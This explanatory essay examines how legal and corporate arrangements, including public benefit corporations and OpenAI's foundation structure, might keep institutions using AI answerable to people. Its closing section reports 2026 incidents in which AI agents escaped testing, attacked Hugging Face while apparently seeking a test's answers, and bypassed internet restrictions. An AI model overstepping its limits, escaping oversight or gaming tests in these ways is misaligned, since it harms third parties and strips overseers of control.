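# Governance reforms that tie institutions' use of AI to human beneficiaries

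## Why institutions answer to people, and how AI could weaken that

Companies and public bodies use AI systems for a growing share of the decisions that their employees used to make, such as which applicants to interview, which suppliers to use and which claims to pay. Several legal and organisational arrangements are meant to keep those decisions tied to the interests of an institution's beneficiaries, the people it should serve. Beneficiaries include its workers, savers whose fund owns its shares, citizens, and anyone else its decisions affect. The arrangements, some of them much older than modern AI, include companies whose directors must by law weigh a public benefit against profit, independent trusts that choose directors, votes for people who invest through funds, board seats for workers, and compulsory disclosure.

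The new interest in these reforms comes from a worry that AI could make institutions less dependent on people. Institutions have had to take account of people partly because they needed people's work, spending and taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI could remove that need bit by bit, and that people would lose their influence over institutions with it, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody planned the change.

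### How people influence an institution today

People's most direct power over a company comes from their work. If staff stop working, the company loses output from the first day, so even the threat of a strike can bring managers to negotiate. People also choose their employers, and an industry with a bad reputation may have to pay more or accept weaker applicants. An employee can also refuse a single instruction, which matters if nobody else will carry it out.

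But a company's need for labour does not by itself give any particular worker this power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between people and AI systems that depend on something people supply. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut one another, and each ends up with only what it would have had without any agreement. A coalition that jointly controls the supply can avoid this. For the same reason, a trade union can win terms that its members could not win individually.

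Customers have similar influence. They can boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to ordinary shopping. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product, and pay for labour has taken around 60% of it for over a century. Most production is therefore work by people for people, and a firm that misjudges what its customers want loses sales even if no one organises a boycott. Owners have more formal influence. Shareholders normally elect directors and can sell their shares if they dislike the result, although some shares pay dividends but carry no vote.

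Public bodies depend on people in other ways. Voters can dismiss a government. Taxpayers fund it, and most pay without being forced to, but they may stop if it angers them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for labour, taxes and soldiers pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police, and officers can refuse an order or ignore an offence.

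A person can ask a court to order a company or public body to stop violating their legal rights, even if the institution doesn't need them for anything. A strike or boycott, by contrast, relies on the institution needing its workers or customers. But the claimant needs a right that covers the decision being challenged, the time and money to bring a case, and someone who will enforce the judgment.

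### The argument, step by step

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. Two kinds of pressure keep these systems serving people. People apply explicit pressure when they vote, strike, sue and choose what to buy. Implicit pressure exists because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

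AI weakens both. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sum to do. An AI system may make that decision too, leaving the worker no harder task to move to. If that happens across most occupations, wages shrink as a share of income, and households that lived on wages have less to spend, so they lose influence as customers as well as workers. Competition speeds this up because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and because firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over.

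Where institutions already reward behavior that harms people, capable AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than employees did. Damage also spreads between institutions, since a company can turn economic power into political power, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Attempts to fix the problem in one institution can shift it to another. If a government taxes the profits from AI and pays every citizen an income, citizens can still buy things, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually have too few resources to protect themselves, and perhaps too few to live on.

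The weakest step in the argument is from people losing their usefulness to people losing their rights, since a vote does not disappear when the voter loses a job. Kulveit and colleagues reply that formal rights can remain in law while gradually losing their effect. Ministers would still sign laws, but AI systems would draft them and advise on what they mean. Oversight boards would still meet, but they would struggle to follow what the AI systems they oversee were doing. A government with automated security forces would also run less risk in cutting back civil liberties, because there would be fewer officers who might refuse orders and protest would be easier to suppress.

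The main real-world example in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the "rentier state", which lives largely on oil or similar income. Such a government can pay elites and the army for loyalty and has less reason to listen to everybody else. The example is only suggestive, because oil states differ from other states in many ways besides taxation. They also still need human soldiers and clerks, so they illustrate the loss of one kind of dependence on people but cannot show what happens when most kinds disappear at once. A commenter on the paper at LessWrong, a discussion forum, also wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence than this example supplies.

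It is also hard to say how far the process has gone. In early 2025 Kulveit and colleagues judged that people still guided most economic activity, and that automated systems made only a small share of choices, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendations. They proposed tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Staff numbers are a poor substitute for either measure, because managers may still make every important decision after a company cuts most of its workforce, or may approve whatever the software recommends even if no one is laid off.

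### Why well-behaved AI systems would not be enough

Much AI safety research tries to make each AI system do what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues claim that achieving this would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because institutions could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions. For example, a company's AI system may cut costs as instructed and within the law, while people who never gave it instructions bear the consequences.

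80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem by a career advice organisation, describes how this might look to people inside an institution. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, who copy it. At this stage, people feel successful and don't feel any loss of power. Later, a company's board tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had the better business strategy. The directors keep their legal authority, but using it becomes so expensive that they stop.

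Critics doubt that this could happen to the people at the very top, because they would have honest AI advisers to warn them. The problem for everyone else is simpler. If a company's AI systems obey its management, making them more obedient does nothing for the company's workers or the applicants it rejects.

### Objections, and what they leave standing

One criticism is that institutions never served people very well, so there is less to lose than the argument supposes. The record gives this some support. Companies have lobbied against public health, states have seized property and enforced discrimination, and markets still sustain human trafficking. Kulveit and colleagues cite such cases and claim only a rough fit between institutions and human wishes. 80,000 Hours adds that populations have grown, become richer and lived longer under these same institutions. The criticism weakens the case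 for preserving present arrangements as they are. It does not refute the claim that AI could make institutions serve people less well, because an institution that treats people badly while it needs them has little reason to treat them better once it no longer does.

The most developed sceptical reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It accepts that human wages may vanish but denies that humans as a whole would then lose control. By default, humans own the data centres and the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition from cheap copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. Presidents and heads of AI companies would keep their formal powers, and they are few enough to coordinate.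 The essay therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people. It guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

That figure is a guess in what its author calls rough notes, but the reasoning behind it is good, and it weakens the most extreme version of the argument. The less extreme version is almost unaffected because, according to the essay, only a small fraction of people would own the capital that matters. A worker or citizen without shares is no better off if power goes to a few hundred people instead of to machines. Ownership is not permanently safe either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position.

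Others put their trust in law. Children and pensioners have enforceable rights although no employer needs their labour, so rights evidently can outlive usefulness. One may answer that they live in states that depend on their working relatives, who also vote. Mohseni offers a way to make the disagreement exact. Let $x_h$ be the share of all resources that people need in order to be as well off as before AI. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its full output that the stronger party could still produce without them, and $\gamma$ the loss that people could inflict on it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output. When $\gamma$ is no larger than $\theta$, a stronger party that cares nothing for people will agree to leave them better off than before only if

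$$x_h < (1-\theta) + \gamma.$$

The term $1-\theta$ measures how much the stronger party needs people, and $\gamma$ measures the loss they can impose on it. Suppose $x_h = 0.3$. If the stronger party could produce only half its output alone, its need for people is worth 0.5, which could be enough by itself. If it could produce 90% alone, that need is worth 0.1, and people would have to be able to impose a loss of more than 0.2.

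Mohseni's stronger party is a population of AI systems, but he notes that where AI remains a tool, the stronger party is the people who control it. Laws then belong mostly in $\gamma$, because fines, injunctions and the removal of directors penalize an institution for ignoring people whether or not anyone needs their work. So the legal objection is sound, but only if the penalty stays large relative to what the institution can produce and somebody imposes it. If people can no longer put pressure on the enforcer, enforcement depends on the enforcer's own concern for them. The model cannot establish how likely this is, because Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that dependence on people falls as AI improves.

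Some critics question whether losing influence is bad at all. In a January 2025 reply to Kulveit's forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett observed that most people do not regret the aristocracy's decline during the industrial revolution. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI systems could be a grave mistake, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. This is a fair warning against rules that keep a human in every decision for its own sake. But people can let someone else decide and still keep the power to dismiss them. The aristocrats' decline also gave other people more influence, whereas the worry about AI is that most people would lose influence at the same time.

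The same essay suggests waiting, because a slow problem leaves time to understand it and better AI will help to solve it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the means of correcting the problem also erode. Mohseni gives a related reason to act soon, which is that any binding promise about the future has to be bargained for, and people will get better terms if they bargain while others still need them. Even someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is unlikely has some reason to want durable rights in place early, provided the drawbacks are small.

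### An example company and five questions

A hypothetical case helps show what such rights would have to do. In it, a listed German stock corporation replaces most of its staff with AI systems while its sales stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3,000 | 400 |
| Yearly turnover | €900 million | €900 million |
| Turnover per employee | €300,000 | €2.25 million |

The change affects each group's influence differently. The 2,600 people who left can no longer strike. The 400 who remain may each be harder to replace, so a small group among them could have more leverage than before. Customers still bring in €900 million a year and can take it elsewhere. Their influence shrinks only if many companies make the same change and household incomes fall. Shareholders keep their votes, and the courts still hear cases.

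Suppose the company now lets an AI system reject job applicants without human review. It could share the savings with its former staff, who would be better off but still unable to change the system. It could publish the rejection rates, which might help a journalist or a claimant in court but wouldn't by itself force the company to change anything. Or someone outside management could have the right to suspend the system until the company fixes it. Only a right to change or stop the decision makes the company answerable. This difference would matter in the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stay comfortable on dividends or a basic income while their part in economic decisions shrinks, and rising incomes would hide the loss.

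Five questions help to tell whether an arrangement would make the example company, or any other institution, answerable in this sense:

1. **Who is the beneficiary?** A right for shareholders does nothing for an applicant who owns no shares.
2. **Which AI decisions does the right reach?** It may cover the sale of the whole company and leave out the purchase of a system that screens applicants.
3. **Who can enforce it?** If only the directors can act on a duty that binds the directors, people outside have to rely on their goodwill.
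4. **Does it depend on headcount or on people's time?** A right that applies only above a certain number of employees may lapse on the way from 3,000 to 400, and a right to review decisions is worth little if the decisions come faster than anyone can read them.
5. **Can those it binds undo it?** Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a restriction on AI costs a company, the more the company gains by getting round it.

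## Public benefit corporations: what the law requires and who can enforce it

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against the interests of other people and a public benefit the company has chosen. It can pay dividends and list its shares like any other company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs. Several American states offer the form. Delaware, where most large American companies register, introduced its version in 2013.

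Leo Strine, then chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, defended the public benefit corporation (PBC) in a 2014 article, which the company law blog Cooley PubCo (2021) recounts. He argued that directors of ordinary companies find it hard to do right by workers and communities because they answer only to shareholders, and that a PBC changes directors' incentives by changing their legal duties. He called this a modest reform. The wording of the statute determines how much power a PBC gives to anyone besides shareholders.

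### What Delaware's statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the rules in eight short sections. A company becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC) through its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The certificate must state that the company is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The statute's examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. Nobody has to approve the choice, so a company can name something it would have done anyway.

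The directors must then run the company in a way that balances three things:

- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the certificate.

The statute doesn't rank these interests or set a minimum for any of them. An applicant whom an AI system rejects has a good claim to be among the people the company's conduct affects, but the directors may still decide that the savings from the system matter more. Their duty covers all of the company's business, including its choice of AI systems. Managers often make that choice, however, so a critic would probably have to trace it back to something the directors did or neglected to do.

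Directors meet their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This test is easy to pass. Suppose an insurer's directors learn that their AI system wrongly refuses one claim in twenty, read a careful report on the problem, and keep the system because human review would cost $10 million a year. Many people would disagree with that decision, but a plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person could agree with it. Customers could still sue over their insurance contracts, as they could with any insurer.

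Delaware law also limits directors' personal liability. A company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, failing to meet the balancing requirement counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest. Owning shares in the company is not a conflict by itself. A plaintiff who won might therefore get a court order against the decision but no damages from the directors.

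The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. Because the board chooses the objectives and standards, it largely decides how its own performance is measured. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it, although its certificate or bylaws can require both. If the company adopts an AI system just after one report, almost two years may pass before the next report covers that system.

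### Who can sue

People affected by a PBC cannot sue its directors for getting the balance wrong. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A separate section limits all suits over the balance to plaintiffs who own enough shares. The subchapter gives no enforcement role to a regulator or attorney general either. A rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim, but the company's PBC status does not strengthen that claim.

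If the company is unlisted, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of its shares. If its shares trade on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth 2 million dollars, whichever is less. For a company worth $V$ dollars whose shares are all worth the same, the smallest stake that may sue is

$$
S_{\text{unlisted}} = 0.02V, \qquad S_{\text{listed}} = \min(0.02V,\ 2{,}000{,}000).
$$

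For a PBC worth 1 trillion dollars, the two rules give very different results:

| | Smallest stake that may sue | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | $20 billion | 2% |
| Listed | $2 million | 0.0002% |

Going public would cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of 10,000. Before the listing, only the company's largest investors could sue, alone or together. Afterwards, any sizeable pension fund could sue, and so could a group of employees who pooled their shares. The dollar limit sets the threshold for every listed PBC worth more than $100 million, because 2% of such a company is worth more than $2 million.

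Even the lower threshold is an extra requirement. Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware company can bring a derivative suit (a claim on the company's behalf) without any minimum holding, according to a law casebook on H2O, a platform for open teaching materials. PBC shareholders must meet the minimum as well as the usual conditions for such suits.

A campaign group could in principle buy $2 million worth of shares in a listed PBC and sue as a shareholder, but the court would apply the same forgiving test. Other shareholders could use the same right to argue that the directors had given too much away, since the directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. The people with the money to sue also tend to gain when a company cuts its costs.

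### How Veeva became a PBC

Veeva Systems sells cloud software that drug makers and other life-science companies use for tasks such as running clinical trials and monitoring drug safety. It went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation. In September 2020 its board formed a committee to look into becoming a PBC, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised it. Shareholders voted on the proposal on 13 January 2021, and Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of those voting had supported it. On 1 February it became the first listed company to convert.

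The size of that majority surprised Cooley PubCo, which knew of only three listed PBCs at the time. Veeva's share structure may partly explain it. The company had about 136 million Class A shares with one vote each and 15 million Class B shares with ten votes each, so the Class B shares carried 52% of the votes. Their holders, who included the founder and chief executive Peter Gassner, could have passed the proposal alone. But other investors must have backed it too, because if every share voted, the opposing 1% came to roughly 2.9 million votes, equal to only about 2% of the Class A shares.

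Investors had little reason to object. Veeva's *Proxy Statement* (2020) said they would keep their rights to elect the board, file proposals, vote on mergers and sue over directors' duties. The ownership threshold would apply only to suits over how directors balanced competing interests. The company did not expect to change any of its financial targets. Its board argued that the new status would reassure customers, attract good staff and appeal to funds that invest in responsible companies, and so help returns. The vote therefore shows that shareholders will accept a public benefit that they expect to pay for itself, but it reveals little about how they would vote if the benefit cost them money.

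Veeva proposed two public benefits: providing products intended to make the industries it serves more productive, and creating high-quality jobs in the communities where it operates. The first comes close to describing the business Veeva already had. Shareholders would still choose every director, but the certificate would require directors to balance shareholders' returns with the interests of customers, employees, partners and communities. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021) reported that the company expected to publish more about its treatment of employees, but that its daily work would stay much the same.

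AI could make Veeva's promise about jobs harder to keep. Suppose the example company had registered in Delaware, become a PBC and adopted the same promise, and its directors now plan to replace 2,600 of its 3,000 employees with AI systems. The plan clearly conflicts with the stated benefit, so the directors have to weigh that harm. If they study the consequences, have no conflict of interest and decide that the lower costs justify the cuts, their decision will almost certainly stand. The 2,600 workers cannot challenge the decision unless they own enough shares, and the shareholders who can challenge it would benefit from the savings.

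The PBC's duty would be the same after it cut its workforce from 3,000 to 400, because nothing in the statute depends on the number of employees. That makes the duty more durable than a right to strike, though it is a much weaker constraint to begin with.

### How a company gives up the status

Delaware originally made it difficult for a company to become a PBC, to protect shareholders from a change they had not agreed to when they invested. Conversion required the votes of 90% of outstanding shares. The 2013 act also gave dissenting shareholders appraisal rights, which let them have a court value their shares and collect that value in cash. The legislature lowered the threshold to two thirds in 2015 and removed the special requirement in 2020, leaving the usual majority of outstanding shares. The statute's section on conversions no longer mentions appraisal rights.

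The 2020 change also made it easier for a company to give up its public benefit status, as Cooley PubCo noted. Directors propose an amendment that removes the public benefit, and a majority of the voting power approves it. Workers, customers and neighbours have no vote. Founders who hold most of the votes can decide the matter themselves.

A PBC can make it harder for shareholders to drop its public purpose by requiring a supermajority vote. Veeva's certificate had such a requirement for a different change. At the meeting where shareholders voted on converting to a PBC, they also voted on replacing staggered three-year terms for directors with yearly elections. The conversion needed only a majority, but the change to yearly elections needed two thirds of the voting power. The people a PBC's purpose is meant to serve depend on its owners to adopt a similar rule to protect it.

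Elon Musk's AI company xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, and the change attracted little notice. *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's official business portal SilverFlume, records that X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023. It registered as a Nevada benefit corporation with the aim of having a positive impact on society and the environment. Its reporting duties were stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada required a yearly outside assessment and a published report.

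xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, which CNBC had reported on. Campaigning lawyers at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had found the change by searching the company's filings. They say xAI had told at least one court and the public that it still had the status.

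Even OpenAI, xAI's opponent in court, seems to have missed the change. Eleven months later, in an April 2025 filing, it still described X.AI Corp. as a Nevada public benefit corporation (OpenAI, 2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, published in October 2025, also named xAI as a PBC alongside Anthropic, although the press had by then reported the change. If a rival's lawyers and a specialist news site got xAI's legal form wrong, an ordinary user had little chance of knowing that the company's duties had changed.

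LASST, which was also campaigning against OpenAI's plan to restructure, concludes that organising AI companies as PBCs is not a robust way to make AI safe. The case of one private Nevada company shows that PBC status can end without public debate, though not how often other companies will give it up. Keeping the status would not have removed every concern either, since a PBC is still run for profit. At a 2026 trial, Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that this applied to xAI, Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

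### Permission to refuse, without an obligation

The PBC form is most clearly useful when somebody offers to buy the company. In an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the public and turned him down. The lenient legal test that makes it hard for plaintiffs to sue for more public benefit would also have protected the directors from a plaintiff who wanted more money.

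An AI company's directors could use the same freedom to refuse a profitable customer or delay a dangerous product. Public benefit corporation status makes less difference to these decisions, though, because directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion and can usually argue that caution protects the company's reputation and therefore its long-term profits. That argument is much harder to make when a buyer has offered a generous price for the whole company.

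Critics object that the statute permits directors to refuse but does not oblige them to. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plan, warned that directors of a PBC have no duty to put its mission above everything else unless the certificate adds one. The critics are right that the statute does not dictate an outcome, but it does require directors to weigh the public benefit. A board that never considered the people it affected would have trouble claiming that its decision was informed, but one that did consider them could still sell to Musk with little legal risk. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, and the statute leaves directors free to choose either way in that situation.

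If a board turns down a high offer, shareholders may vote the directors out at the next election. The new board can then accept the offer or propose that the company stop being a PBC, so the directors who refused mostly gain time. Yearly elections like those Veeva's board proposed would shorten that time, because shareholders could replace the whole board at once instead of waiting for staggered terms to expire.

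The Associated Press adds that shareholders generally dislike the form because it moves power from them to the board. Veeva's vote is an exception, perhaps because its shareholders expected to lose little. If the form does move power this way, management becomes somewhat less answerable to shareholders without becoming answerable to the workers, customers or rejected applicants it affects. This may still be worth having when the directors are conscientious, but it offers no remedy when they aren't.

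Evidence from AI companies partly supports the critics. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google's parent Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI, which moved from a charity to a capped-profit structure and then to a PBC, and with Anthropic. She concludes that all three put money before mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal form. Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of legal form, especially when all three need enormous sums to build and run AI systems, and the comparison can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done as ordinary corporations. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the PBC label alone will change a company's behaviour. Listed PBCs such as Veeva, the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are far smaller than the largest AI companies, so they are weak evidence of what happens there.

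Much therefore depends on what a company adds to the statutory minimum. OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' returns when deciding safety and security issues, a condition that Transformer attributes to Delaware's attorney general. Anthropic has a special class of stock that lets a trust elect directors. The statute requires neither arrangement, so a PBC may have nothing similar.

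## OpenAI: a charity in control of a public benefit corporation

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT. The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Only shareholders can enforce a PBC's balancing duty. The Foundation is OpenAI's most powerful shareholder and has a legal duty to the public, and state attorneys general can take it to court if it neglects that duty.

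### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. The nonprofit's directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without any investor's consent.

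OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, accusing him of a pattern of deception. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, goes through The New Yorker's account of what happened. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, had collected seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman should not run the company, and sent them as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and some investors considered suing the directors. Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair.

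The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision, but they could not keep the company running without the people who supported him. The board might have done better if it had explained its reasons more fully, since it told the staff little and much of its evidence stayed private. Still, a charity's right to replace a company's leaders has little practical value if using it would leave the company unable to operate.

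### The 2025 restructuring

Investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024, on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would give up control of the company and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

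The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to persuade them not to object to its recapitalization plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described "extensive negotiations" with the company in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In the version of the plan they accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the new public benefit corporation.

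*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Leaving aside any newly issued shares, that would require the company to be worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would bring. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

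The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N shares. As long as the Foundation holds them, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove those directors. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell the company. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the PBC's board.

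Other shareholders have some power over the directors too. A two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can remove a director, according to Not For Private Gain, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Suppose each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation, holding a fraction $f$ of them, votes against a removal. The fraction of the remaining shares that must vote in favour is then

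$$q = \frac{2/3}{1-f}.$$

| Foundation's stake | Share of the other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 0% | 67% |

Selling its shares would therefore make it easier for investors to remove the directors the Foundation appoints, including for putting the mission first. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors, so it would still choose the replacements.

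The stake also means the Foundation would risk more money by repeating what the board did in 2023, when the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the business. If the Foundation replaced the PBC's leaders now, and staff and investors left in response, it could lose much of the money it relies on for its charitable work.

### What the memorandum requires on safety

OpenAI's main promises on safety are in a memorandum of understanding between the Foundation and the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware imposed largely parallel conditions. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end it without the other's written consent. It gives users, employees and other members of the public no right to enforce it, so they rely on the two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case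 are "all of humanity."

Clause 8 requires the PBC's certificate of incorporation to make directors consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. For those decisions, this requirement overrides their usual PBC duty to balance the mission with the interests of shareholders and others affected. The Foundation can enforce the clause by replacing directors, and California can go to court under the memorandum. Either would have trouble proving a breach, because directors who approve a risky model can argue that wide access to AI serves humanity.

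The clause also covers only some of the company's decisions. Not For Private Gain criticized it for not explicitly covering lobbying, for example. If OpenAI replaced many of its workers with AI, or let an AI system reject job applicants, the directors would probably have only the usual duty to balance interests.

Under clauses 9 and 11, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safety measures and can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety and security actions, and the Foundation can enforce that contract. California must receive a copy. It can sue if the Foundation takes away the committee's powers, but the memorandum requires only advance notice of material changes to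 those powers.

These are the strongest powers in the agreement, but an outsider cannot tell exactly which actions need the committee's approval. This is because the memorandum refers to a written decision the nonprofit's board made in September 2024, and Not For Private Gain could not find a public copy of it.

The committee also needs time and expertise. Not For Private Gain doubted that a few part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. Clause 13 partly addresses this by letting the Foundation demand the PBC's staff, research and AI models free of charge for its mission, though those staff would be checking their own employer's work. If the Foundation and the PBC disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

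**Separate directors.** Clause 10 bars the committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from the PBC's board. He can attend its meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get. Clause 14 required that, within a year, one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. California can easily check compliance with these rules because OpenAI announces its directors. However, neither clause stops the committee's other members from sitting on both boards, and the memorandum gives outsiders no say in who joins the Foundation's board.

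People who sit on both boards know the business they are meant to supervise, which may help them spot problems, but they also have to judge decisions they helped make. Not For Private Gain argued that if most of them are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the PBC's directors means almost nothing. The power's main effect would then be to protect those directors from large investors such as Microsoft.

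**Notice to the state.** Clause 19 requires the Foundation to give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change in who controls the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The state can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense, but it has no veto, so it would have to persuade a court to stop the change. Clause 2 also does not stop the Foundation's board from giving up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control under that clause. The people who sit on both boards could therefore vote to end the arrangement that limits them, although they would have to defend the decision as consistent with their duty to the mission.

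Other clauses require OpenAI to provide information. The PBC must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than the PBC statute requires. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter. It must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the PBC's certificate.

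### Who made the decisions in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California later alleged in a lawsuit that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

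The committee's explicit power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, because the agents ran on experimental models still in testing. Its responsibility for overseeing safety during development did apply. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If so, nobody in OpenAI's management or on the committee could have ordered the agents to stop during the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The public accounts do not make clear whether the committee knew of those signs.

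OpenAI then slowed some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

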